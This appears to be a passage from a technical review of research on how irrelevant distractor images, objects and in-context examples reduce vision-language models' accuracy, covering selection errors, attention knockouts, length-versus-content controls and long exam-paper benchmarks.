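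The decline does not seem to come from pictures being smaller in a larger grid, because GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 declined in the same way when they received the images separately. GPT-4V even did better with the grid on many tasks. The published fits for Gemini 1.0 are identical in both layouts, which looks like a copying error.

Some of the lost points came from refusals. When given 36 separate images, GPT-4V returned nothing for 425 of the 5,072 OK-VQA questions (8%), and the testers counted these as errors.

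Larger sets also lowered scores on the digit task, but less regularly. This was the only task with distractors from a different source. LoCoVQA cannot show whether unrelated photographs do less harm than similar ones, because the task changed along with the distractors. Reading a bright digit among photographs is a different task from answering a question about a cake among pictures of other food.

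### Distractors inside a single picture

The relation between distractor and needle is easier to control when both are in the same picture. To control it, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) built the Idis dataset, introduced in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*. They took 4,050 photographs, each with one main object from one of nine classes, such as bird, fish or vehicle, and used an image generator to add one to four other objects. An "aligned" object fits the right answer, as a birdcage does beside a bird. A "conflicting" object fits another class, as a birdcage does beside a car. An "irrelevant" object, such as a television, fits none of the nine.

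People inspected the results, and 367 of 48,600 images had to be remade. A second part of Idis contains geometry problems with extra figures placed beside their diagrams.

The testers used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. Conflicting objects reduced accuracy most on the photographs, and adding more of them reduced it further. Aligned objects reduced accuracy little or not at all. By the definition above, an aligned object is hardly a distractor, since a birdcage, for example, is some evidence for a bird.

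On the geometry problems, by contrast, the irrelevant additions hurt performance the most. These were tables of data, and Bae and colleagues suggest that they looked too unlike a geometric figure. The labels also mean something different here, since a second circle counts as aligned with a problem about a circle even though it doesn't hint at the answer.

Extra objects didn't make the models reason for longer. In a repeated test on the photographs, the average response from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking shrank slightly, from 397 tokens with one added object to 361 with four. Distracting sentences in the question did lengthen its reasoning on the geometry problems, from 2,558 words with one sentence to 3,181 with four. Those sentences came up in nearly every response, while extra figures came up in only about a quarter.

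When the testers wrote the distracting text into the picture, it had a similar effect to extra objects, so whether a distraction comes through the image or the prompt seems to matter more than whether it is text. Bae and colleagues propose that the model keeps returning to text in its prompt but reads an image more or less once. Their measurements fit this idea but cannot rule out less direct influences from the image.

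Visual distraction therefore can't be detected from the length of a response, but the content is more informative. Bae and colleagues counted the visual details that Qwen3-VL mentioned in its reasoning about the photographs. When fewer than 20% of these details involved conflicting objects, the model was right more than 97% of the time, and when more than half did, it was almost never right. Accuracy rose when the final answer was prevented from drawing directly on those details, which suggests that they contribute to the error.

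In the photograph task, the model must give the class of "the main object", but a large addition can make it unclear which object that is. In one example, Qwen3-VL was given a picture of a flat sea creature next to a tyre. Its reasoning described the tyre as more prominent, and it answered "Vehicle". The human checkers rejected pictures in which the original object had changed or was partly covered, but their published criteria don't require it to remain the most prominent one. In a separate set with pasted objects of three sizes, accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower with the largest objects than with the smallest. Some of that gap may reflect reasonable disagreement about which object is the main one.

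Bae and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model. Its drop in accuracy again depended on how the added objects related to the right answer, and its longer responses were less accurate.

### Examples that do harm

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, studied labelled examples, the hardest of the four cases. The main test uses small photographs from four classes, so chance accuracy is 25%. Models first classify each picture without examples, then with a growing number of correctly labelled examples before it.

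Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had an accuracy of 0.88 without examples and 0.12 with four. Its accuracy recovered only partly with eight. Three other closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro, did not show a similar drop.

The Sonnet figures come from a single run of between 24 and 40 pictures. The drop is far too large to be sampling error, since with 24 pictures it would be from 21 correct answers to 3. Whether Sonnet really fell below chance is less certain, because random guessing would get 3 or fewer of 24 right about one time in nine.

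Accuracy fell in eight of 11 open models. The smallest Qwen2-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, dropped from 0.94 to 0.43 after one example and was at 0.38 after 64. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 0.96. The distinction between models that collapse and models that resist is not clear-cut, though, because Rostami's resistant group includes LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which fell from 1.00 to 0.71.

The early drop makes length an unlikely cause, and copying the example's label can explain nearly the whole loss. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2-VL-2B repeated that example's label for 83% of the pictures. The label should be correct for about 25% of all the pictures. If the model got the other 17% right, its accuracy could reach at most about 42%, almost exactly the 43% that Rostami measured.

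Rostami's test with invented labels shows that the effect of examples depends heavily on whether the model needs them. All four closed models, including Sonnet 4.5, learned the labels, scoring between 0.50 and 0.89 with eight examples. So Sonnet could use examples when it had no other way to answer, even though it did badly with them when it already knew the answer. Examples can also help by showing the form of the answer. Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 0.18 to 0.29 on a multiple-choice science test with 16 examples, but lost 8 points on a test of everyday visual questions.

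We cannot attribute these results to the example images alone, because every example in the three versions of the test had a label, and copying a label is an error about text. An unlabelled photograph of a cat, for example, might have done no harm.

### Which distractors do most harm

In both the Idis photographs and Rostami's tests, the harmful material suggested a particular wrong answer. *MoGround* (2026) tested images that did little to suggest one, adding an image to questions that a caption already answered. The image changed at most 0.3% of the correct answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three other open models. But these models answered every question correctly from the caption alone, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal a moderate effect.

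Similarity is the other likely factor, though most of the evidence for it is indirect. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), text distractors that were closer in meaning to the question lowered accuracy more and led to longer reasoning. *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes MuKA, a system that searches for documents to answer a question about a picture. Its top result was more often a document about the pictured subject that lacked the answer than the document that contained it. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that models did worse at comparing scenes when the objects in them were more alike, but that task requires every scene, so none is a distractor.

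Similarity may also help sometimes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that frames from one film could be easier to search than unrelated pictures, because models have seen more such sequences in training. Likewise, tables beside the geometry problems in Idis did more harm than extra shapes did.

No experiment described here varies the similarity of whole distractor images while holding everything else constant. Idis keeps the main object fixed but adds objects to the same picture. Huynh and colleagues drew their distractors at random and list the effect of particular distractor properties as an open question.

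The album could provide a cleaner test. A tester would place each truck picture among 99 landscapes, then among 99 street scenes without trucks, then among 99 pictures of dogs, keeping its position and the number of tokens the same. Half of the truck pictures would contain a dog. A model influenced by the dogs in the other pictures would answer "yes" too often when asked whether the truck picture contains one, and would lose points on the half without a dog.

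## Picking the wrong image and misreading the right one

Suppose a model reports a dog in the truck picture when there is none. It may have mistaken another photograph for the truck picture and described the dog in that one. This is a selection failure, in which the model relies on the wrong image. Or it may have identified the truck picture but been influenced by dogs elsewhere in the album. This is in-context corruption, in which distractors cause an error even though the model has identified the right image. A better search would prevent selection failures but not in-context corruption.

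Let s be the share of questions on which the model picks the right image, a₁ its accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₀

If a is the accuracy in the oracle condition, where the model gets only the needle, the loss splits into two terms:

a − accuracy = s × (a − a₁) + (1 − s) × (a − a₀)

The term with s is the cost of corruption, and the term with 1 − s is the cost of wrong picks.

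Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about truck pictures correctly when it sees each picture alone, and 50% when it uses the wrong picture. It will score about 70% on the album if it picks the right picture 44% of the time and reads it as well as before. It will also score about 70% if it picks the right picture 99% of the time but answers only 70% of those questions correctly. In the second case, misreading the right picture lowers the score by almost 25 points, while picking the wrong one lowers it by less than half a point.

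Other researchers also separate finding the evidence from reading it. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) treats choosing an image as a step before reading its content. *MultiHaystack* (2026), a benchmark of about 40,000 images, videos and documents, counts failures to find the evidence separately from failures to interpret it. The models tested often retrieved a conspicuous image instead of the video that held the answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) gives a clear example, from text, of a₁ falling while s stays at 1. Five language models did 13.9% to 85% worse on longer inputs even when they could retrieve everything relevant.

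### Three models and up to six images

In November 2026, Huynh and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in three open models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They used 9,052 multiple-choice questions from the five vetted benchmarks described in the previous section. These were CLEVR (3,554 questions about the sizes of simple solids), CV-Bench (2,560 about counts, positions, depth and distance), MIMIC (1,500 about counting), What'sUp (820 about where one object is relative to another) and BLINK (618 about low-level perception, such as relative depth).

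Each question came with its needle and 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 distractors in random order. The inputs were short. In the main Qwen2.5-VL runs, an image took at most 1,280 visual tokens, so six images filled at most about 6% of a 128K window. The testers removed phrases such as "in the image" from the questions in all runs, including those with a single image, so when there were several images the model had to work out from their content which one the question was about.

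Models often favour a particular answer letter, so the testers repeated each question with its options rotated until the correct option had appeared in every position once. Mean accuracy is the average over these repetitions. Circular accuracy counts a question only if the model gets every repetition right, so a model that always answers "A" scores zero. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of four independent repetitions, its mean accuracy is 90% and its circular accuracy is 66%. If that chance falls to 80%, circular accuracy falls to 41%, so the same decline in performance looks much larger on the circular measure.

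Accuracy averaged over models and benchmarks fell by 3.7 points with one distractor and 13.3 points with five. The drop was largest on What'sUp, at 23 to 32 points with five distractors, compared with 6 to 8 points on BLINK.

Huynh and colleagues measured selection by asking each model which image it should use for the question, with "First image", "Second image" and so on as the options. The table shows percentages averaged over the five benchmarks. Picking at random among six images would be right 17% of the time.

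| Model | Right picks, five distractors | Mean accuracy, needle alone | Mean accuracy, five distractors | Circular accuracy, needle alone | Circular accuracy, five distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.7 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 51.4 |
| InternVL3 | 67.2 | 79.4 | 65.8 | 70.5 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 30.2 | 76.8 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |

CLEVR gives the clearest example of corruption. With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right scene 99.4% of the time, but its circular accuracy fell from 70.7% to 36.4%. Wrong picks can therefore account for at most 0.6 of the 34.3 points lost.

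That calculation assumes that a model answering directly uses the same image it picks when asked to choose one. The table gives reason to doubt this, because the three models lost almost the same accuracy, between 13.1 and 13.6 points on the mean measure, even though they differed greatly in how often they picked the right image.

LLaVA-OneVision's results on CLEVR are especially hard to reconcile with the assumption. It picked the right scene for only 29.8% of questions, yet its mean accuracy was 71.6% with five distractors, against 79.0% with the needle alone. Under the formula, even if it read the correctly picked scenes as well as it read the needle alone, it would have had to answer 68% of the remaining questions correctly from the wrong scene. This is implausible unless the questions are very easy to guess, because the distractor scenes did not contain the property in the question.

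More likely, LLaVA-OneVision had trouble with the question that asked it to pick an image. With three distractors, it chose the second image in 35% to 60% of cases, depending on the benchmark, although the needle was there only about a quarter of the time. Its rate of correct picks therefore probably understates how often it used the right image when it answered directly. Huynh and colleagues conclude that this model fails mainly by selecting the wrong image, which may be true when it is asked to pick one but doesn't follow for its ordinary answers.

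### Naming the needle and deleting the rest

Huynh and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a model with all the images present. In direct prompting, the model gets only the images and the question. In named prompting, the prompt also gives the number of the relevant image and tells the model to ignore the others. In two-step prompting, the model first picks an image, and a new prompt then names that image as the relevant one, even if the pick is wrong. In a further test, they deleted every image except the model's pick before asking the question.

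The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's average scores in per cent on the five benchmarks.

| What the model gets | Mean accuracy | Circular accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Needle alone | 80.5 | 70.7 |
| Six images, direct prompt | 67.4 | 51.4 |
| Six images, needle named | 69.7 | 45.6 |
| Six images, model's pick named | 68.8 | 44.4 |
| Model's pick alone | 76.7 | 66.9 |

Naming the needle recovered 2.3 of the 13.1 points of mean accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL had lost, or 18%. Two-step prompting recovered 11%, or 25% counting only the questions on which the model had picked the right image. Naming lowered Qwen2.5-VL's circular accuracy, and Huynh and colleagues report that, averaged over all three models, it recovered none of the loss in circular accuracy.

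When the model picked the correct image, deleting the others recovered all the lost accuracy. This was almost guaranteed, because the model then receives the needle alone with the direct prompt, exactly as in the oracle condition. The result with wrong picks included is more informative: deletion reached 76.7% accuracy, recovering 71% of the loss.

The 18% is harder to interpret because it averages very different results. At five distractors, naming recovered 58% of the lost mean accuracy on CLEVR and 50% on What'sUp, but it lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 to 4.3 points on the other three benchmarks.

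The wording of the prompt may explain some of those extra losses. Besides identifying an image, the named prompt ends with an instruction to answer with exactly one letter and no punctuation or explanation, while the direct prompt just asks for the option's letter. On CV-Bench with a single distractor, circular accuracy was 68.6% with the direct prompt and 41.7% with the named one. Adding one image lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points under the direct prompt, so the distractor is unlikely to have caused the further 27-point drop. Testing the named prompt on a single image would have shown the effect of the wording, but the testers didn't do this.

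We can partly avoid this problem by comparing each prompt's accuracy with one distractor to its accuracy with five. Qwen2.5-VL's mean accuracy fell by 9.4 points with the direct prompt and by 4.5 points with the named prompt. By this comparison, naming the needle prevented about half of the loss from the four additional distractors, which is much better than 18%, but the remaining loss is still substantial.

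On CLEVR, naming raised circular accuracy from 36.4% to 53.0%. If Qwen2.5-VL had already been relying on the right scene 99.4% of the time, naming should have added almost nothing. The model therefore made some of its errors with the direct prompt because it did not stick to a scene it could identify. The 17.7-point gap that remained after naming is firmer evidence of corruption. The prompt's wording explains little of this gap, because the model scored 68.2% with the same prompt and one distractor.

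The other two models responded differently. Neither naming the needle nor deleting every image except the model's pick consistently improved InternVL3's score. When InternVL3 picked the right image, however, deletion restored the single-image score and naming did not, as with Qwen2.5-VL. Deletion was the worst method for LLaVA-OneVision, because after a wrong pick it removes the only image with the answer.

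Naming may help so little because the number in the prompt does not reliably direct attention to the image it refers to. *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026) tracked attention in InternVL3.5-8B, a later model in the InternVL series, as the model wrote out its reasoning. When the text mentioned "Image 2", attention often spread almost evenly over all the images. These figures are averages over many attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention computation, so a few heads could still have focused on the second image.

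### Cutting links inside the model

Prompting tests show that distractors interfere but not how their content reaches the answer. Huynh and colleagues traced the route using attention knockouts on Qwen2.5-VL. A knockout sets the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity before the model turns scores into weights. The resulting weight is zero, so the receiving token gets nothing from the other one in that layer, and its remaining weights increase so that they still add up to one.

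They measured the effects of knockouts on two groups of questions, using circular accuracy with five distractors. "Broken" questions are the 2,323 that the model got right with the needle alone and wrong with the distractors. "Preserved" questions are the 4,118 that it got right both times. The model got the other 2,611 questions wrong with the needle alone. Repair is the share of broken questions that a knockout makes right, and damage is the share of preserved questions that it makes wrong.

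In the table, "later text" means everything after the last image: the question, the options, the instruction on how to answer, and the answer position (the final token, where the model produces its answer). Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Figures are percentages.

| Links cut | Repair, layers 0–8 | Repair, layers 9–17 | Repair, layers 18–27 | Repair, all layers | Damage, layers 9–17 |
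|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 34 | 56 | 7 | 76 | 5 |
| From distractors to later text | 19 | 47 | 7 | 57 | 5 |
| From distractors to answer position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| From everything earlier to each image | 29 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 57 |

Cutting the links from distractors to later text in layers 9 to 17 repaired about 1,090 answers and damaged about 200. This worked almost as well as hiding the distractors from all other tokens in those layers, and 92% of the answers it repaired were also repaired by full hiding. Cutting only the links to the answer position repaired very few answers, and knockouts in the late layers also repaired few. These results serve as controls, showing that disturbing the model does not by itself correct many wrong answers.

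These results suggest that distractors affect the answer in two steps. If the question is where the wineglass is, the question tokens first collect information from all six pictures, including the wrong ones. The answer position then draws mostly on text tokens, which get more than 90% of its attention. Its attention to the question peaks at 46% in layer 14, within the band of layers where the knockout works best. By that point, the question tokens already carry some of the distractors' content.

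The question tokens favour the needle only slightly. Averaged over layers, the needle received 57% to 66% of their attention to images with one distractor, depending on the benchmark, and 23% to 39% with five. If the needle's margin over each distractor stays the same, the simplified attention arithmetic from the first section predicts a fall to between 21% and 28% with five. The measured shares were slightly higher, but the margin was still far too small to keep most of the attention from going to the five distractors.

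The total attention images receive is a poor guide to distraction. Adding five more images raised it only from 3.6% to 5.1% at the answer position. Bae and colleagues added objects to a single picture and likewise found that attention to the image stayed flat between one added object and four.

The most complete knockout hid the distractors' visual tokens from the rest of the model in every layer, so none of their visual content could reach the answer. It still repaired only 76% of the broken answers. The remaining failures may come from the shifted positions of the other tokens or the extra markers between images. Some may also be on borderline questions, since one wrong answer across the repetitions is enough to fail a question on the circular measure.

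### Do images leak into one another?

An earlier hypothesis was that the mixing occurs in the images' own tokens. In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed that visual details of one picture enter the model's representation of another, which they call cross-image information leakage. In their example, a model correctly describes a picture of yellow tulips shown on its own, but chooses "yellow tulips and red roses" for the same picture when a picture of red roses is added.

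The test used 500 pairs of pictures. For each pair, the model could choose a caption for the target, one for the other picture or one that merged the two. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct caption the highest probability when it saw only the target, but gave all three captions nearly equal probabilities when it saw both pictures. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B also chose merged captions more often when both pictures were present. Qwen3-VL-8B, from the next generation, chose them less often, but its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 76.7%.

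A merged caption shows that the answer mixes two pictures, but not where the mixing happened. The model could keep the tulips and roses separate in the image tokens and combine them later in the question tokens. It could also fail to restrict its answer to one picture, which would be closer to a selection failure.

Park and colleagues looked for leakage between pictures in the image tokens themselves. They averaged the final vectors of each picture's tokens and measured how similar the averages were across a set of four pictures, processed first separately and then together. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the similarity rose from 0.340 when the pictures were processed separately to 0.366 when they were processed together. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the one model also covered by Huynh and colleagues' knockout experiments, it was 0.336 separately and 0.335 together. This measurement therefore gives no evidence of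 leakage in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although an average over hundreds of tokens could miss the transfer of a single detail, such as a colour.

Those knockouts provide less further evidence against leakage than they seem to. Cutting the links into each image in layers 9 to 17 repaired 10% of broken answers, compared with 47% for the links to later text. But the mask blocks information from everything before an image, including the opening instructions as well as earlier images, and it does this for every image, including the needle.

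The 57% damage suggests that the mask disrupted the model in some other way. None of the questions requires a comparison between pictures, so separating the pictures should do little harm to answers that were already right. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, documents a similar problem in Qwen3-VL-8B. Blocking a set of links between two images lowered accuracy on a shape-matching task by 17.4 points. On about half of the questions, the block also pushed the length of the model's internal vectors outside its normal range. On the questions where the length stayed normal, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points.

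Zhang also tried a gentler intervention, which kept the total attention between the images unchanged but spread it evenly over the first image. This lowered accuracy by 17 to 32 points on two matching tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and few of the shape-matching questions left the normal range. A model therefore needs the links between images to match a shape or a point in one picture with its counterpart in another, even though those links can also cause errors.

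The mask comes from *More Images, More Problems?* (Das, Bulat and colleagues, 2026), which also introduced the MIMIC benchmark. That paper applied the mask to the deeper half of LLaVA-OneVision during fine-tuning, so the model could adapt to it, and the mask helped. Huynh and colleagues applied it to the middle layers of a different model without any training, so its poor result in the knockout test does not contradict the earlier finding.

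Layer depth also matters. In LLaVA-OneVision, Das and colleagues found a good deal of attention between the visual tokens of different images in the early layers and little in the deeper ones. In layers 0 to 8 of Qwen2.5-VL, the mask repaired 29% of broken answers, while cutting the links to later text repaired 19%. If images do contaminate each other, we would expect to see it in these early layers.

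The other knockouts give a rough idea of how much leakage there could be. Across all layers, hiding the distractors from everything repaired 76% of broken answers, while hiding them only from later text repaired 57%. The extra 19 percentage points must involve some other route. The obvious candidate is that distractors alter the needle's tokens, which the question's tokens then attend to, though the markers between images are another possible route. None of the four knockouts tests leakage directly by cutting only the links from distractors to the needle.

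Tokens draw only on earlier ones, so later images cannot alter the tokens of the first image. If leakage were the main cause of errors, a needle placed first should therefore be largely unaffected by distractors. It would not be protected from errors that arise through the question, because the question comes after all the images.

### How far one model supports a general claim

The evidence that distractors do harm beyond selection comes from three models, but the evidence that this harm travels through the text comes from only one. More than half of the broken questions in that evidence (1,331 of 2,323) use CLEVR's computer-generated scenes. The main result doesn't depend on CLEVR, because cutting the links to later text in the middle layers repaired between 44% and 54% of broken questions on every benchmark. The mask on the images was much less consistent, repairing 4% on CLEVR and 53%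 on BLINK. On BLINK, which has only 89 broken questions, it repaired slightly more than cutting the links did.

Other models can pass visual information through their text tokens. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 families on single images. They ran a model on one picture and replaced the vectors of its text tokens with those from a run on a second picture that had a different answer. If the model then gave the second picture's answer, it was getting visual information from the text tokens.

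In Qwen3-VL-4B, the answer followed the text for 91% of questions about the relative position of objects in natural photographs, but for only 3% of questions about what an object was. The model normally answered recognition questions directly from the image tokens, but it shifted towards the route through text when the prompt listed the permitted answers.

All of Huynh and colleagues' questions listed the possible answers, and many were about spatial relations. Models rely most on text tokens under these conditions, so distractors may well affect the answer in a different way when the question is open, such as "What animal is this?"

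Salazar and colleagues also show that a knockout can reveal what a model can do without a link, rather than what it normally does. Cutting the direct links from the image to the last token barely lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, even on recognition, where the model normally uses them. It used the information in the text instead. Qwen2.5-VL may do the same with distractors. The 3% repair from cutting the distractors' links to the answer position does not prove that these links are harmless, because the misleading content could still have arrived through the question. The 47% repair is stronger evidence, because it shows that removing one route often restores the right answer.

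None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Knockouts require access to a model's internal computation, which outside researchers do not have for closed models. Comparing direct, named and two-step prompting needs only ordinary access, so anyone could do it with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Ending every prompt with the same instruction, and also running the named prompt with the needle alone, would avoid the ambiguity in the Qwen2.5-VL results.

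## Whether length or content does the damage

Adding 99 photographs can harm an answer about the truck picture in two ways. The longer input makes each token spread its attention over more tokens, and something shown in the extra photographs, such as a dog, can end up in the answer. The knockouts in Qwen2.5-VL could not separate these explanations, because hiding a distractor's tokens removes both the attention they receive and their content.

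Length and content call for different remedies. If length causes the errors, a developer could use fewer tokens per image, but if content causes them, even a short set of images will lead to errors when it includes distracting ones.

### What dilution predicts

In the simplified attention arithmetic from the first section, suppose the needle scores 3 higher than each of n distractors. Its share of the attention that goes to images is then

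share = 1 / (1 + n × e⁻³)

Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the share is 0.80 with five distractors and 0.17 with a hundred. To hold the share at a level s, the margin Δ has to be

Δ = ln n + ln(s / (1 − s))

Holding it at 0.80 requires a margin of 3.0 with five distractors, 6.0 with a hundred and 8.3 with a thousand. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of distractors, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

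A margin of 3 may be too high. Huynh and colleagues measured the needle's share of attention in Qwen2.5-VL with one distractor, and that share corresponds to an average margin of only 0.3 to 0.7, though some attention heads may have much larger margins.

Content affects the same formula through the scores, which can differ between distractors. If one of the five distractors matches the question as well as the needle does, the needle's share drops from 0.80 to 0.45. That distractor takes as much attention as 20 ordinary ones, since e³ is about 20.

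A distractor's effect also depends on what it shows, not only on how much attention weight it receives. If a black image takes a fifth of the weight, it dilutes the information the token gets from the needle but adds little else. A picture of a dog with the same weight causes the same dilution, and it also interferes by adding irrelevant information about the dog.

Length can also do harm without dilution. For example, a long input places pictures at distances from the question that were rare in the model's training.

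### Shortening the input

In January 2026, Das and colleagues tested the effect of length by shortening the inputs. They showed sets of ten pictures to 2024 versions of LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, and asked the models to count objects that appeared in three of the pictures. They then averaged neighbouring visual tokens, without retraining the models, so that the same ten pictures took up fewer tokens.

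Cutting the number of tokens four- to eightfold improved counting in every model. LLaVA-OneVision normally uses 730 tokens per picture, or 7,300 for ten, but it did best when all ten pictures together took roughly 730 to 1,460 tokens.

Averaging also discards detail, which might itself have made counting easier. As a control, Das and colleagues shrank each picture and enlarged it again before the vision encoder processed it, which blurs the picture but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Blurring did not help, and they concluded that most of the harm from extra pictures comes from the longer sequence.

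Simple dilution cannot explain this result, however. Averaging shrinks the needles and the distractors by the same factor. If every picture has t tokens, a needle's share against n distractors is

t × e^Δ / (t × e^Δ + n × t)

and t cancels out. The gain must come from something else about long sequences, such as unfamiliar positions, or from the averaging itself.

Averaging tokens also removes different information than blurring the image does. If the averaging happens after encoding, the encoder still processes a sharp image, so the averaged vectors can reflect details that blurring would have destroyed. Averaging evens out single tokens with unusually high attention scores, which could weaken a distractor that matches the question by accident. A closer control would average the tokens and then repeat each average to restore the input's original length.

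Averaging only the distractors' tokens would also be informative. Dilution does predict a gain in that case. With a margin of 3 and a hundred distractors, cutting the distractors' tokens to a quarter would raise the needle's share from 0.17 to 0.45.

Another experiment in the same paper stitched each set of pictures into one large image while keeping the number of tokens roughly constant. Scores rose in 16 of 24 combinations of model and task, and the average change across all 24 was a gain of 3.2 points. Individual results varied widely. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 15.8 points at finding the odd one out but lost 9.6 at naming the kind of object common to all the pictures. Splitting the input into separate images therefore does not cause most of the harm. Stitching leaves both length and content nearly unchanged, so the experiment cannot show which of the two is responsible.

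The task of naming the object common to a set of pictures provides some evidence against length as the cause of the damage. Every picture in the task is relevant, and accuracy stayed largely stable as the sets grew to eight pictures, while it fell on two tasks that included irrelevant material. But extra pictures can make the naming task easier by ruling out wrong candidates, which might hide harm from length.

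### Black images in place of distractors

Huynh and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing every distractor with a solid black image of the same dimensions, which removed the content but kept the number and positions of the visual tokens the same. They ran this control on the three open models and five benchmarks from their selection experiments.

One black image lowered mean accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 3.7 for one real distractor. Five black images lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with 13.3 for five real distractors. The loss was therefore about three quarters smaller with black images.

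The split varies by benchmark. The table averages the three models' losses with five extra images, in percentage points.

| Questions | Loss, real distractors | Loss, black images | Share of loss left with black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 13.0 | 1.5 | 12% |
| CV-Bench | 12.2 | 2.7 | 22% |
| BLINK | 7.1 | 1.5 | 22% |
| What'sUp | 27.0 | 6.1 | 22% |
| MIMIC | 7.4 | 4.1 | 55% |

Length explains the largest share of the loss on MIMIC's own questions, which partly reconciles the two papers. Black images alone lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score there by 4.0 points, compared with 5.2 for real distractors. Black images lowered scores even more on What'sUp. MIMIC stands out mainly because its real distractors added only about 3 points to the loss from length, compared with 21 on What'sUp.

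The kind of question may explain the difference. In What'sUp, a distractor can show another object in one of the positions listed as answers. MIMIC's distractors contain none of the objects to be counted, so there is little in them that a model could count by mistake.

The two experiments also used different tasks. Das and colleagues' pooling test required the model to add up objects from three pictures out of ten, while Huynh and colleagues' questions needed one picture out of six at most. A long input may hurt performance more when the model has to combine evidence from several pictures. Pooling also changes both the length and the content of what reaches the language model, so its benefit does not measure the effect of length alone.

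The black-image test used only six images, so it does not show that length alone would still do little harm with a hundred. In text tasks, longer inputs have lowered accuracy even when models could retrieve all the relevant material.

### Is a black image really neutral?

The control uses black images to add length without content, but their tokens probably attract less attention than a photograph's. If the needle's margin over a black image were 6 instead of 3, the needle would keep a 0.99 share of the attention among five black images, compared with 0.80 among five photographs. Replacing the photographs with black images would then remove most of the dilution as well as the misleading detail. The three quarters of the damage that Huynh and colleagues attribute to content may therefore include some that occurred because photographs drew attention away from the needle, without suggesting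 a wrong answer.

A blank image can also affect a model in ways that added length does not explain. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how readily models refuse requests. In 11 of the 15 settings where a blank image clearly changed how readily they refused, neutral text with the same number of tokens did not reproduce the change.

A second control could replace the distractors' visual tokens with random vectors of matching magnitude. This would keep the distractors' length and the scale of their vectors while removing what they show. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this to the picture that the question was about, and accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points in 13 models.

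Tests with distracting text, where length is easy to match, give further evidence that content does the damage. *MoGround* took questions that a model could answer from a picture and added either the picture's true caption, a caption from another picture, the true caption's words in scrambled order, or a neutral sentence repeated to the same length. In all seven models, the true caption changed the most answers and the neutral sentence the fewest.

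In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), the same irrelevant text usually changed answers more when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image. Length cannot explain that difference, but the tests used distracting text, and the result may not carry over to distractor images.

### Exam papers of up to 44 pages

*TestHallVQA* (Yu and Zhang, 2026) tests models on longer inputs of realistic pages. It draws 10,242 questions from 382 illustrated exam papers in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A model gets the pages only as images, along with an instruction such as "Please answer question 3(b)ii," so it has to find the question on the page before answering it.

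In the oracle condition, the model gets only the one to four pages that the question needs. The testers then add pages from the same exam to bring the total to 10, 20, 30 and then 40, or until the exam runs out. They start with any pages between the relevant ones and then work outwards. The longest exam has 44 pages. A language model, Qwen3-30B, marks the answers. In a check on 1,000 answers, its average marks for four models were within one percentage point of the human markers' averages.

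The table gives accuracy in per cent for models from 2024 and 2025 that could take the longest exams at full resolution.

| Model | Relevant pages only | 10 pages | 20 pages | 30 pages | 40 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 80.4 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 80.7 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 60.1 |
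| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.3 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 62.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.2 | 56.4 | 48.7 | 42.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.0 | 45.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 24.7 |

The page counts are upper limits, since exams in the last column average about 37 pages. GPT-5's accuracy on these exams was 65.59%. The 63.45% given in the paper's text is a combined score for accuracy and robustness.

The columns do not cover the same questions. Only long exams can supply 40 pages, so the last column uses 859 of the 10,242 questions. To save money, the testers ran the closed models and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on a sample of 1,000 questions, and only 88 of those are in the last column. GPT-5's fall of 20 points is therefore the difference between its score on 1,000 questions and its score on 88 of them.

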